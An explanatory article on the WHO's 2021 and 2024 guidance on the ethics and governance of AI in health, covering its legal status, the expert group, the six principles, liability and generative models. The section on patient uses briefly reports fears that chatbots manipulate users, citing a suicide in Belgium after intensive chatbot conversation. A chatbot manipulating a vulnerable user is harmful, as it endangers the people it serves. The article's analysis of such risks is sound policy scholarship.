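# The World Health Organization's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI in health

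## Who writes the WHO's guidance on AI, and what force does it have?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Since 2021 it has published advice on how governments, companies and health services should use artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and public health. Most of that advice is in two documents. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, published in June 2021, contains six ethical principles. A follow-up published in January 2024 deals with large multimodal models, the WHO's term for generative AI models that take one or more types of input, such as text or images, and produce varied outputs. The same group of outside experts advised on both documents, and no country has to follow either.

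### What the WHO can require of its members

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) divides the organisation into three bodies. The World Health Assembly, made up of delegates from the Member States, meets every year and sets policy. An Executive Board of 34 people prepares the Assembly's agenda and carries out its decisions. The secretariat consists of the Director-General and the staff, who may not take instructions from any government.

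Only the Assembly can create new legal duties, which it does through conventions (treaties) and regulations. It can adopt a convention on any matter within the WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote, but the convention binds only the Member States that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Every Member State must consider whether to accept it within 18 months and give reasons if it declines. Regulations bind all Member States except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline.

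Regulations are the stronger tool, but the Assembly can use them for only five subjects: quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease; the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices; standards for diagnostic procedures; standards for the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade; and the advertising and labelling of those products. A lawyer could perhaps argue that software that finds tuberculosis on an X-ray comes under diagnostic procedures, but a principle such as respect for human autonomy would be much harder to fit under any of the five.

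The Assembly can also make recommendations on any health matter. These are not binding, but governments have voted for them, whereas secretariat staff can publish guidance without a vote. Such guidance fits most naturally under the WHO's general function of providing "information, counsel and assistance". Both AI documents are guidance of this kind, as is the WHO's separate advice for regulators.

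The Assembly's work on digital health shows what a vote involves. It adopted a global strategy in 2020, after more than two years of consultation. When the Executive Board later discussed a framework for a new strategy, for 2028 to 2033, low- and middle-income countries warned that new technologies could speed up the extraction of their data, as Health Policy Watch reported in *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over 'Data Sovereignty'*. The secretariat can publish guidance on AI faster because it doesn't have to settle such disputes first, but governments make no commitment to act on that guidance.

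The 2021 report's main readers are health ministries, and it offers its practical advice "only as a starting-point" for decisions that depend on local context. The guidance has no legal effect on a company until a government or purchaser puts parts of it into a law or a contract.

### The expert group

The WHO held its first consultation on the ethics of big data and AI in 2017 at the University of Miami, where the bioethicist Kenneth Goodman led the work. In September 2019 the Director-General appointed the WHO Expert Group on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health. People from governments, intergovernmental agencies, universities, civil society and industry met from 2 to 4 October that year to start work on the guidance, according to the WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*.

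Two WHO departments ran the project, through Andreas Reis, who co-led the Health Ethics and Governance Unit in the research department, and Sameer Pujari of the digital health department. Effy Vayena of the Swiss university ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the expert group, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant based in France, was the lead writer. The process took about 18 months, most of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and members also prepared interim advice on contact-tracing phone apps in that time. The report appeared on 28 June 2021, when WHO (2021) announced it as the first global report on AI in health. Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, more cautiously call it "apparently the first" to offer global guidance. They were not independent of the project, since Goodman sat in the expert group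 and Malpani, Pujari and Reis are among his co-authors.

The executive summary gives the number of experts as 20, but the acknowledgements list 21. Both are in the full text, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, republished as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The 21 worked in 17 countries. Eight were in low- and middle-income countries: two each in India and South Africa, and one each in China, Jordan, Tunisia and Uganda. Their fields included medicine, public health, law, human rights, technology and ethics. Timo Minssen, for instance, came from a centre for biomedical innovation law in Copenhagen, Andrew Morris from the research institute Health Data Research UK, and Maria Paz Canales from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group in Chile.

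None of the expert group's 21 members worked for a technology company. Going by their listed affiliations, none worked for a health ministry either, although health ministries are the guidance's main readers and the WHO says the group included experts from them. The closest was Roli Mathur of the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government research body.

Companies, regulators and campaign groups took part as presenters, observers and outside reviewers. Katherine Chou of Google and Alex Wang of the Chinese technology company Tencent gave presentations at expert meetings. The drug maker Takeda, the US Food and Drug Administration, the Council of Europe and Amnesty International's technology programme each had an observer. The 27 outside reviewers included a staff member of the European Medicines Agency and someone from ADA Health, a digital health company. Rights groups had more reviewers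 than industry did, with three from Privacy International and two from Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights. The lists of participants don't show whose comments changed the text.

The WHO used the same 21 people for the 2024 guidance, with the same co-chairs and lead writer, though the text again gives the number as 20. The work went much faster this time. According to the short methods annex in WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), the group met every two weeks for about four months and reached agreement by consensus. Members first mapped the uses and risks of the models and added a literature search. They then sorted their recommendations by who is responsible at each stage, from building a model to using it in care.

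The second document received less outside scrutiny than the first, with two observers, down from eight, and eight reviewers, down from 27. Two of these people still came from Privacy International, but the lists include no medicines regulator or large technology company. The haste is understandable, given how quickly the models were spreading. But the experts applied the principles they had agreed in 2021 without reconsidering them, so the second document is not an independent check on the first.

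The expert group is still at work, and it advised on the WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which covers how ethics committees should review studies that use or test AI. Seventeen of the original 21 members remain. One of the four who left is Daudi Jjingo of Makerere University in Uganda, and nobody on the new list works in a low-income country. The number of outside reviewers is back to 27, but 22 of them work in Japan or New Zealand. As with the 2024 document, the WHO states that participants declared their interests and that it judged none of these interests significant.

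### The ITU, the Global Initiative and Delft

The ITU's edition of the 2021 text came out of a partnership that predates the expert group. In July 2018 the ITU set up a Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which it ran with the WHO. The group aimed to create a standard way of evaluating AI methods for diagnosis, triage and treatment, and anyone could join for free, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*. More than 1,000 experts took part regularly over five years, according to the group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. They completed 36 documents, fewer than planned.

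At a meeting in Berlin that ended on 2 June 2022, the focus group approved the WHO's 2021 report as its own first deliverable. This was not a fully independent endorsement, because the two bodies overlapped heavily. Reis chaired the focus group's working group on ethics (Fraunhofer HHI, *Ethics and governance of AI for health*, 2021), and he and Pujari edited the ITU edition. Thomas Wiegand, who chaired the whole focus group, had been a presenter at the WHO's expert meetings. The approval also added no legal force. The ITU classes the document as "informative", and mandatory provisions belong in its formal Recommendations.

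The focus group closed in September 2023. Its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, had started that July with a third partner, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. The initiative held its third annual meeting in Hangzhou, China, from 16 to 18 September 2026. Three Chinese national institutions hosted it, and more than 700 people from 41 countries attended, according to a WHO press release carried by WebWire as *Advancing AI for health* (2026).

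The initiative's plans from that meeting for 2026–27 are mostly about tools. Its working groups intend to produce guidance on evaluating AI systems, with matching tools for regulators, and standards for describing and exchanging health data. They are also running a benchmarking challenge to see whether hospitals can test a model on real patient data while keeping the data on site. The same programme includes a guide to innovation and intellectual property, which the three agencies launched in July 2026. Alain Labrique, who directs the WHO's digital health and AI department, told the meeting that accountability is becoming more urgent as AI moves towards autonomous agents, and that human oversight should be proportionate to risk.

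The organisers had also asked for examples of AI already in use. They received 121 submissions covering more than 80 countries and selected six to present. The press release has no figures on what any of the six did for patients, so the meeting is better evidence of interest in AI than of its benefits.

The WHO also relies on universities. In March 2025 it named the Digital Ethics Centre at Delft University of Technology, in the Netherlands, as a WHO Collaborating Centre on AI for health governance. Bishen reported in *USAID budget slashed by 83%, and other top health stories* that the centre would support AI policy, advise the WHO and lead training. Jeroen van den Hoven, who has been in the expert group since the beginning, works at the same university. Such arrangements can cost the WHO little. Goodman and Litewka, who lead an older collaborating centre in Miami, state that they receive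 no funding for it. The WHO's European office has its own advisers on AI. In 2025 it picked ten people from 330 applicants for a first term of two years (WHO/Europe, 2025).

### Money and staff since the US withdrawal

Inexpensive help matters more to the WHO than it did in 2021, because the organization is short of money. In January 2025 the United States, then its largest donor, announced that it would leave, and it completed its withdrawal a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid 'Significant' Funding Constraints* (2026). The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and in May 2026 it was still nearly $1 billion short of that amount, Think Global Health reported. It also reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 67 to 36. The Director-General cannot freely move money to underfunded areas, because donors earmark most of what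 they give.

The WHO's workforce fell from 9,457 in December 2024 to 8,569 a year later, a drop of about 9%. In Geneva, where the AI guidance originates, the workforce was on course to shrink by 28% by the middle of 2026. The number of consultants, who include the lead writer of all three documents, fell by 22% over comparable periods.

In February 2026 the WHO closed its Policy, Law and Human Rights Unit, and the unit's two leaders, Natalie Drew Bold and Michelle Funk, announced that they were leaving. Health and Human Rights Journal's *Health and Human Rights News* (2026) links the closure to the restructuring that followed the US withdrawal. The closure may do little direct damage to the AI work, since the unit was best known for its work on rights in mental health care and neither leader appears in the acknowledgements of the AI documents. But those documents appeal to human rights throughout,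 and the WHO now has fewer human rights specialists.

The ethics unit seems to have been merged with research support, though it is unclear how many posts the ethics staff lost. According to the WHO, the old Health Ethics and Governance Unit trained officials, advised WHO staff and hosted the secretariat of the committee that reviews the WHO's own research. By 2026 Reis, its former co-lead, was a senior ethics officer in a Research and Ethics Ecosystem Strengthening Unit, which someone else headed. Maria Guraiib, another member of the old team, still worked for the review committee. After the reorganisation, the digital department had AI in its name and Pujari as "AI Lead".

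A smaller WHO has to choose what to keep doing, and K. Rifat Hossain argues in *The Machine in Geneva's Basement* (2026) that it should stop competing as a producer of documents and instead certify whether AI-generated guidance is correct. Hossain worked for the WHO for nearly two decades and is now director of development at Health Policy Watch, which published the opinion piece in August. He describes a ministry official who needs to turn a WHO guideline into a national protocol. She once had to wait for WHO staff or a consultant, but now she gives the WHO's openly available guidance to an AI assistant and has a usable draft the same day. If the WHO responds by automating its own drafting, Hossain argues, any money it saves will prove that Member States could have saved the same money by doing the work themselves. Without WHO certification, he warns, nearly 200 governments could each generate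 their own health advice, some of it wrong, with no common standard of quality.

The first half of Hossain's argument is persuasive for routine reports and adaptations, but less so for the AI guidance, where most of the effort went into getting experts from 17 countries to agree. His prediction that governments will pay less is a guess, as he more or less admits when he says the forecasts are his own, and Member States have just approved two successive 20% rises in their fixed dues. His remedy also needs more than he allows for, because checking AI-written protocols would take clinicians and statisticians who know local conditions, and the WHO is shedding staff. Unless the Assembly adopted something binding, no ministry would have to submit its protocol for checking, or change it if the WHO found a mistake.

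## What do the six principles of 2021 require?

Many lists of ethical principles for AI already existed when the WHO's expert group wrote its own. The experts estimate in the full text, which the ITU republished, that about 100 had appeared in the previous decade, and Goodman and colleagues cite an analysis of 36 of them. Effy Vayena, co-chair of the expert group, surveyed such lists with Jobin and Ienca in 2019. They found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, responsibility and avoiding harm, while privacy, human dignity and sustainability came up less often.

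None of the lists was both worldwide in scope and specific to health. Britain's National Health Service, for instance, released a code with ten principles in 2019, but it was only national. Most countries had no law on AI in health care, and the experts feared that guidelines from different bodies would contradict each other. Adding another list does not obviously solve that problem, and most of the headings in the WHO's list were already familiar. The duties under those headings are more distinctive, because they concern patients, clinics and health ministries rather than technology in general.

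### Where the principles come from

The experts start from human dignity and four duties they regard as uncontroversial: to avoid harming people, to promote their well-being where possible, to treat them fairly, and to respect their interest in making informed decisions about their own lives. Bioethicists know these duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. According to a footnote in the ITU edition, the book is highly influential but does not settle the matter for everyone.

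Some of the six principles follow easily from the four duties. Protecting autonomy restates the duty to respect people's decisions, promoting well-being and safety combines the duties about harm and benefit, and ensuring inclusiveness and equity is a form of fairness. Transparency, responsibility and responsiveness are harder to trace to a duty. They make more sense as ways of checking whether people are meeting the duties, since a patient can hardly contest a biased decision that nobody will explain. The experts agreed on the list by consensus and don't spell out how the principles relate to the duties.

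Doctors owe patients special care because patients depend on them for information about their illness and its treatment. The WHO guidance argues that if software takes over part of that work, the programmers who design it should take on the same obligations. Human rights law binds governments to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whatever governments do. The WHO's experts still see a need for ethics alongside the law, because a single decision often involves several considerations that someone has to weigh.

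### The duties under each principle

The principle of autonomy requires that humans stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. Clinicians must be able to override the software, which should, where appropriate, rank several options instead of giving one answer. Patients' informed consent should cover the use of algorithms in their diagnosis or treatment. That consent is valid only if people can refuse without losing essential services and nobody offers them extra inducements to agree. Governments must protect privacy through data protection laws, which should make it easy for people to see their own health data and move it elsewhere.

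The guidance is less clear about how much control humans need. Humans remain "in control" in the executive summary but in "full control" in the chapter on the principles. Two sentences later, the experts allow oversight to vary with risk, as long as it is "meaningful". In a later chapter, they accept that software may make specific, well-defined decisions if there is compelling clinical evidence that it makes them better than a human does. They argue that leaving such decisions to doctors could lead to avoidable illness and death with no benefit.

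These statements conflict if a human has to make every medical decision, because "full control" then rules out delegation and contradicts the later chapter. If it is enough for humans to choose which tasks to hand over, overrule bad results and take a task back, the statements are compatible. The experts' examples favour this looser reading, since they include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision and keeping the machine's autonomy reversible.

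But the looser reading works only if people are still able to step in. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that less likely, and so does loss of skill. The experts imagine doctors who can no longer read an X-ray unaided and cannot act when the system fails. They ask for back-up plans, but a hospital whose doctors have lost the skill is not in full control in practice. The report's annex of practical advice also requires a clinician to interpret the information that an AI system provides, so a hospital that followed it to the letter could not delegate the decisions that the main text allows it to.

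Under the principle on well-being and safety, a product must meet regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy before it reaches patients. Funders, developers and users must then keep measuring how well it works and whether it harms particular groups. Harm includes mental harm, and a diagnosis can do more harm than good to someone who cannot get treatment or who faces stigma as a result. The experts mention an app from the AI company DeepMind that predicted acute kidney failure. It gave two false alarms for every correct alert and, by their account, did not improve patients' outcomes.

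For transparency, developers should publish or document enough information for the public to debate a system before anyone builds or deploys it, including its assumptions and limits and how they collected, processed and labelled the data. For explainability, which is a separate requirement, the people affected should get an explanation they can follow, as far as possible. Tests must also take place where health workers will use the system, compare its performance by race, ethnicity, gender and age, and have independent oversight. Hospitals and health agencies should publish how they decided to adopt the system.

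Responsibility first requires a clear specification of what a system can do and under what conditions. The experts also call for "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during its development and use, and agree with its designers where humans should supervise it. People harmed by an algorithm should have prompt redress, which can include compensation, sanctions and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. A hospital is responsible for its algorithms' decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how they were reached. The experts suggest holding all the parties jointly responsible, whatever each intended, so that they cannot pass the blame to one another.

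The principle of inclusiveness and equity covers access and bias. AI products should work with the devices and networks available in low- and middle-income countries, and developers should allow for different languages. If a minority is too small in the training data, developers may need to oversample it so that the system works as well for that group as for others. One of the report's examples is a US algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm treated Black patients as less sick. Researchers estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients receiving extra care by more than half.

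Under the principle of responsiveness and sustainability, designers and users must keep checking whether a system works in practice, and institutions need a way to stop using it if it doesn't. Health services should introduce only what they can maintain, because under-resourced ones too often end up with technology that nobody uses or repairs. Developers should limit their systems' energy use, while governments and companies should prepare for retraining and job losses.

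### The pregnancy predictor in Salta

The report includes a case study by Maria Paz Canales, a member of the expert group, that touches on all six principles. She recounts in the ITU edition that the Argentine province of Salta signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2017 to use AI to prevent adolescent pregnancy and school dropout. The local government collected the training data by surveying adolescents from vulnerable populations about their age, ethnicity and household size, whether their bathroom had hot water, and whether they were pregnant. Supporters claimed that the algorithm could predict with 86% accuracy whether an adolescent would become pregnant.

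Once the partnership became public, local experts found two faults. The test data were almost identical to the training data, so the 86% was very weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on new people. The survey data were also unsuitable because they recorded who was already pregnant, and a forecast would have needed data from five or six years before a pregnancy.

The system failed on safety because officials had no valid evidence that it worked. It also failed on transparency, and Canales argues that outsiders would have found the flaws more easily if they had known more about the data sets and the hypothesis behind the model. It failed on autonomy because neither the adolescents nor their parents had consented to predictions about something so private. The equity problem was unusual. Poor people are often missing from training data, but here the developers used data from vulnerable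 groups to target vulnerable people, who would bear most of the stigma.

Those people probably had no chance to contest what officials did next, which is a failure of responsibility. Canales describes no role for patients or clinicians in the design, which human warranty would require. Under the principle of responsiveness, officials should have reviewed the system after the criticism and perhaps abandoned it. According to Canales, it was still in use in 2021 in other Argentine provinces and in at least two other countries, Brazil and Colombia.

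The algorithm's statistical flaws were reason enough to reject it, but the principles would matter more if it had worked. An accurate list of the teenagers who were going to become pregnant would still have been made without their consent and would have exposed them to discrimination. The experts accept that such ethical concerns can be reason enough to reject an accurate system. However, the account comes from a digital rights advocate and includes no reply to the criticism from Microsoft or the province.

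### When the principles conflict

All six principles supported the same conclusion in Salta, but they often conflict. An algorithm that people can explain may be less accurate than one they can't. Collecting more data from minorities may reduce bias, but it also exposes them to what the experts call data colonialism, in which outsiders use people's data without due respect for their consent, privacy or autonomy. Strict consent rules protect privacy, but if too many people opt out, researchers may lose data that would have benefited everyone.

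The experts' general advice is to weigh all the relevant principles, hear different perspectives and decide through a process that people will consider fair. They do not rank the six principles, which is defensible because any fixed order would sometimes give absurd results. If consent always came first, a health ministry could not use outbreak data from anyone who objected. But without a ranking, two ministries could weigh the same facts, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the guidance.

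The experts go further on a few conflicts, and these passages are more useful than the general advice. They say it may not be desirable in medicine to put transparency ahead of accuracy, as some people propose, because doctors sometimes use treatments before anyone understands how they work. They give more weight to sound evidence from prospective trials, which test a system on new patients, than to an explanation of how it reaches its results. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do without consent. They also warn against simply comparing benefits with risks, because a new drug could always seem more important than a "low risk" to privacy.

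### Governance and the call for bans

The report's last chapter, on governance, contains 33 recommendations, most of them for governments. The experts want data protection laws and independent authorities with the power to enforce them. They also want support for communities that control their own data, as Māori in New Zealand and First Nations in Canada have sought to do. They say governments and universities that help to develop AI should keep an ownership interest in the results, so that the people who supplied the data can get the products. They also suggest prizes and direct funding as alternatives to intellectual property rights.

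The experts are sceptical of self-regulation by companies. A doctor has a legal duty to put patients first, whereas a developer works in the interests of a company and has no professional body with real power to punish bad practice. The experts therefore suggest that companies consider licences or certificates for developers of high-risk AI, including AI for health. They would also require public-private partnerships to disclose their terms. Health ministries and other public bodies should assess an AI system's likely effects before choosing it and include marginalised groups in the decision.

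The experts want regulators to demand evidence from randomised trials, not only tests on existing data sets. They admit that such trials are slow and expensive, and that the results may not hold for software that keeps changing. A country with a weak regulator could rely on approvals from richer countries, but a system that suits a well-equipped hospital may recommend unsafe or unaffordable treatment elsewhere. The experts also ask the WHO to consider drafting model legislation. They want international agencies to agree on a common plan, because they fear that governments and companies chasing quick profits will otherwise ignore ethical standards.

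The strongest demand is in the earlier chapter on the principles. The experts say there that governments should ban or restrict AI that violates or endangers human rights, fails to conform to other principles or regulations, or would be used in a setting that is not ready for it, such as a country without data protection laws. According to the ITU edition, more than 100 countries had such laws. Taken literally, the demand would require the dozens of others to restrict medical AI, including tools that could make up for a shortage of specialists. The experts don't list particular uses to ban, and the demand does not reappear in these terms among the 33 recommendations, so each ministry has to work out for itself what the demand covers.

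### Are the principles too abstract?

A common objection to ethical principles is that nobody can use them to build or buy anything. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) argue that the WHO's list is too abstract for developers. Their co-authors include Andreas Reis of the WHO and Jeroen van den Hoven of the expert group, so the criticism comes partly from inside. Goodman and colleagues, who also worked on the report, agree that principles alone give no guidance and that programmers and governments need specific tools. The expert group itself argued that companies struggle to turn ethical norms into practice and may weaken them in the rush to market, an argument that applies equally to the WHO's own list.

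The annex best shows what the principles require, with separate advice for developers, ministries, and health-care institutions and their staff. Developers should identify who will use a system and where, look for groups that are under-represented in the data, and decide how long to keep the data. The annex also lists technical standards for them, such as Health Level 7 for exchanging health records. Ministries should compare an AI system's cost-effectiveness with that of traditional technology and let patients refuse AI. They also have a duty to treat people whose disease an AI test detects. Hospitals should check that a system fills a real gap and keep reviewing it after they introduce it.

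This answers the objection fairly well for buyers. An official in Salta who used the annex would have had to ask how the province had collected the data, whether anyone had tested the algorithm prospectively and whether families could refuse. An honest answer to any of these questions should have stopped the project.

The annex gives developers less help, since many of the items for them are questions, such as which approaches would reduce risk, with no indication of what a good answer would be. It sets no limit on how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another and does not specify how to measure fairness. One of the firmer items, that hospitals should use only AI with fully disclosed source code, is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the experts doubt that regulators would learn much from reading the code and want them to take proprietary rights into account.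 Ihaddouchen and colleagues recommend more specific tools, including model cards and datasheets, standard documents about a model and its data.

### How researchers treat the principles

The same team reviewed how far research on AI in hospitals deals with the six principles. They searched four databases and Google Scholar for English-language publications up to December 2023 that were about AI for inpatients and discussed at least one of the principles or an equivalent idea. Of 4,770 records, 673 qualified. Two reviewers searched each text for keywords and judged whether its authors addressed a principle in depth, for instance through extended reasoning or in their methods, or only mentioned it. The team looked separately at the 44 studies that developed a particular AI application.

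| Principle | In depth, all 673 studies | In depth, 44 studies developing an application |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

About two-thirds of the 673 studies appeared after the WHO published its principles in 2021, but the average number of principles a study treated in depth was 2.0 both before and after. Ihaddouchen and colleagues conclude that greater awareness of AI ethics has not necessarily led researchers to engage with it more broadly or deeply.

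This is weak evidence about the WHO's influence in either direction. The reviewers looked for ideas, whether or not a study cited the WHO, and one of their examples of in-depth treatment is a paper on predicting deaths in intensive care from 2016, five years before the guidance. Nobody knows what researchers would have written without the guidance, and two and a half years is a short time for it to change how they design their studies. The percentages also overstate how much attention ethics gets across all hospital AI research, because the review excluded studies that discussed none of the principles.

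The 44 development studies are more informative because each had a system in which to apply the principles. Only three treated responsibility in depth, and none of the systems had been put into routine care. Sustainability may have been neglected because standard checklists for reporting clinical AI studies rarely cover it, and regulators and funders seldom require an environmental assessment. The geography of the research is also a problem, because the principles are meant to apply globally. The first author worked in a high-income country in 83% of the 673 studies and in a low-income country in none.

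## What does the guidance on large multimodal models ask, and has it kept up?

The expert group left generative AI out of the 2021 report because it saw no sign that such models would reach clinics and patients so soon. ChatGPT then gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The WHO responded in 2024 with guidance on large multimodal models.

The experts kept the six principles, but these models are harder to govern than earlier medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two tasks. A regulator can test a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays by giving it chest X-rays, but no comparable test exists for a model that can answer questions in any field and perform tasks it wasn't trained for. Patients can also use such a model at home, without a clinician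 to spot a wrong answer. The large technology companies that make most of these models have no history of developing health products, so they may lack health companies' habits of privacy and quality control.

### Five uses and their risks

In clinical care, the first of the five uses the experts describe, several US health systems were already testing a model that drafts doctors' replies to patients' messages. The drafts needed heavy editing. In another US study, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for nearly 80% of 195 questions from an online forum, though that is weak evidence about whether patients would have got better. The main danger is a false answer that looks just like a true one. In one test, language models summarising a simple set of facts made something up between 3% and 27% of the time. Because most medical training data come from rich countries, the models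 can also give advice that poorer countries cannot carry out.

Patients use the models to look up symptoms, and may come to use them as personal health assistants or to find clinical trials. Errors are more dangerous here because patients often have no basis for doubting the answer. Private details may leak, and some people may never see a doctor. The experts also fear that chatbots could manipulate users, and cite a person in Belgium with anxiety who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. A single case cannot show how common such harm is, or how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

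The benefits are easier to see in clerical work. Documentation takes between a quarter and a half of a doctor's time, according to one study the experts cite, and one doctor said note-taking software saved two hours a day. But a small change in a prompt can produce a completely different patient record. The experts therefore oppose fully automating most of this work, although they expect checking a draft will still be less of a burden than writing it.

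In medical education, a model can simulate a patient with a rare disease, but students may learn to trust it over their own judgement. In research, it can summarise papers and help design drugs. It can also invent references and reinforce the neglect of studies from low- and middle-income countries.

### When a whole health system relies on the models

Automation bias gets worse as more staff rely on the same tool. The experts also warn of "moral de-skilling", in which doctors who let a chatbot settle difficult ethical questions lose the ability to do so themselves. If the supplier then withdraws the model, or updates it only for richer countries, a hospital has to manage without a tool whose work its staff can no longer do.

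Few suppliers can afford to build the largest models. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2020, almost 70% of new AI PhDs were taking jobs in companies, up from about 20% in 2004. Commercial priorities can also end useful work. In 2023, Meta disbanded the team behind ESMFold, a model that had predicted the structures of more than 600 million proteins.

A more abstract worry is that the models will displace human authority over knowledge. People mistake plausible text for knowledge and publish it, later models learn from it, and the errors build up. The experts think people with no doctor to consult are especially at risk, because the training data are unlikely to include people like them and nobody is there to correct a bad answer. That part of the argument is persuasive, but the broader claim is hard to test. One of the main remedies, a notice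 that a machine wrote the text, also seems too weak for a danger on that scale.

### One chatbot, three stages

The guidance has over 40 recommendations, according to the WHO count that MLO reported in *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Nearly half are about developing a model, and most of the others are about providing it as a product or deploying it in health care.

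The developer is the technology company that trains the underlying general-purpose model. The 2024 guidance makes the developer responsible for the quality of the training data because only the developer decides what goes into it. The developer should assess the risks to people's rights before processing their data, keep the data up to date and tell later users what is missing from it. Workers who label data or filter out violent material should get a living wage and counselling. Patients and clinicians should take part in the design from an early stage, and testers should try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming.

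The experts want governments to audit this early work, set requirements for security and energy use, and provide public computing power and data sets to companies and universities that accept ethical conditions. Their example of public support is BLOOM, a language model that about 1,000 academic volunteers, the company Hugging Face and others trained with French government funding, using $7 million of computing time. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, so public projects would need far more money to offer a real alternative.

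If a developer never intended its model for hospitals, the experts say, it could refuse to license the model for medical products, and block health questions or attach a clear warning to the answers. If it does neither, it takes on the duties of a company whose model is used in health care. The experts also say developers should design these models for "well-defined tasks", a phrase they carried over from 2021. That recommendation fits general-purpose models badly, because they are useful largely because nobody has to define their tasks in advance.

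Next, a software firm (the "provider") adapts the model to answer questions about wounds, pain and medicines. Most of the recommendations at this stage are for governments. A regulator should assess and approve the chatbot before patients use it, and the companies have to prove that it works as advertised. They may have to show the regulator the source code and the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. They should also assess the chatbot's effects on safety, privacy and human rights, and independent auditors should check that assessment before and after the launch. The firm's own obligations increase the more it changes the underlying model. Hospitals should try a tool that supports clinical decisions only in an authorised trial or a supervised "sandbox" until a regulator approves it.

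The firm sells its chatbot for a medical purpose, so the chatbot probably counts as a medical device. But a patient could put the same question to the underlying model at home, and that model probably isn't a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. The experts recognise this grey zone and want governments to ban health and "wellness" applications that fail to meet common standards. They take no position on whether regulators should assess every general-purpose model or only the largest, because they fear that rules for all models would protect the biggest companies, which can most easily comply. That fear is reasonable, but taking no position leaves the rules least settled for people who use a chatbot without a clinician.

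The hospital, as the deployer, should not use the chatbot where it knows that biased data or other faults make it unsuitable. It should make warnings easy to see, tell users about errors that have harmed people and, in serious cases, switch the chatbot off. It should also ask for versions in the languages its patients speak. Health ministries and universities should train staff to recognise automation bias.

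Under the guidance, once a model is used on a large scale, independent auditors should assess its effects and publish the results broken down by age, race and disability. The guidance doesn't define "large scale", so one hospital's chatbot might not be audited. A government without a capable regulator can still write such requirements into a purchase contract, which may be the document's most practical advice for poorer countries.

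### Who pays when a model causes harm

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, and she has a stroke. The provider can blame the training data, the developer can blame the provider's changes, and both can point out that a regulator approved the product. The experts want her to be able to claim compensation however hard it is to divide the blame.

One option is a presumption of causality. The patient would have to show that a company or the hospital had breached a relevant duty, and that the AI's performance had probably contributed to her stroke. The court could then presume that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove fault. The experts suggest that governments consider strict liability because companies are rushing poorly understood models to market, but they worry that it could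 discourage the use of increasingly sophisticated ones. That worry carries more weight if better models prevent medical errors, because discouraging their use would then also harm patients.

A third possibility is a no-fault fund like those that pay for vaccine injuries. This would be easiest for patients, but somebody has to finance it, and companies that don't contribute would have less reason to be careful. The experts recommend that governments establish liability along the whole chain, but don't choose among the three options. They also admit that compensation may depend on whether patients know that a model played a part in their care.

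The guidance's presumption of causality comes from the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Part of the idea survives in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The revised directive treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A claim that a hospital used a chatbot carelessly would still depend on national law. The WHO's European office has also urged governments to clarify who is liable, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to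 clarify liability for AI in healthcare*.

### What has changed since January 2024

The experts cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown that these models could do a wide range of tasks. That doubt is now out of date. General-purpose models work across most of medicine, and OpenAI reports that the leading ones often outperform experts at diagnostic reasoning and at summarising clinical information. The experts' warning that passing a medical exam is not the same as providing safe care has held up better. OpenAI itself describes a gap between what the models can do and how people use them.

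The WHO also promised to update the guidance as the technology changed. No revised edition appears to have come out by late 2026, and the WHO's online overview, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, lists the guidance under its original title. The WHO has instead published documents on narrower subjects, including the one on research ethics and a June discussion paper on the use of AI in making health policy (WHO, 2026). The discussion paper returns to a concern from 2024, "epistemic injustice". Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy* explains that the term here means AI may favour evidence that is easy to count over lived experience and Indigenous knowledge.

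The WHO became a deployer in April 2024, when it launched S.A.R.A.H., a chatbot with an animated face that gives advice in eight languages on subjects such as diet, smoking and stress. The WHO called it a prototype and warned that its answers might be wrong. Bloomberg reported that month that S.A.R.A.H. had described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in trials, although US regulators had approved it in 2023. The WHO had followed its advice about warnings but not about keeping training data up to date.

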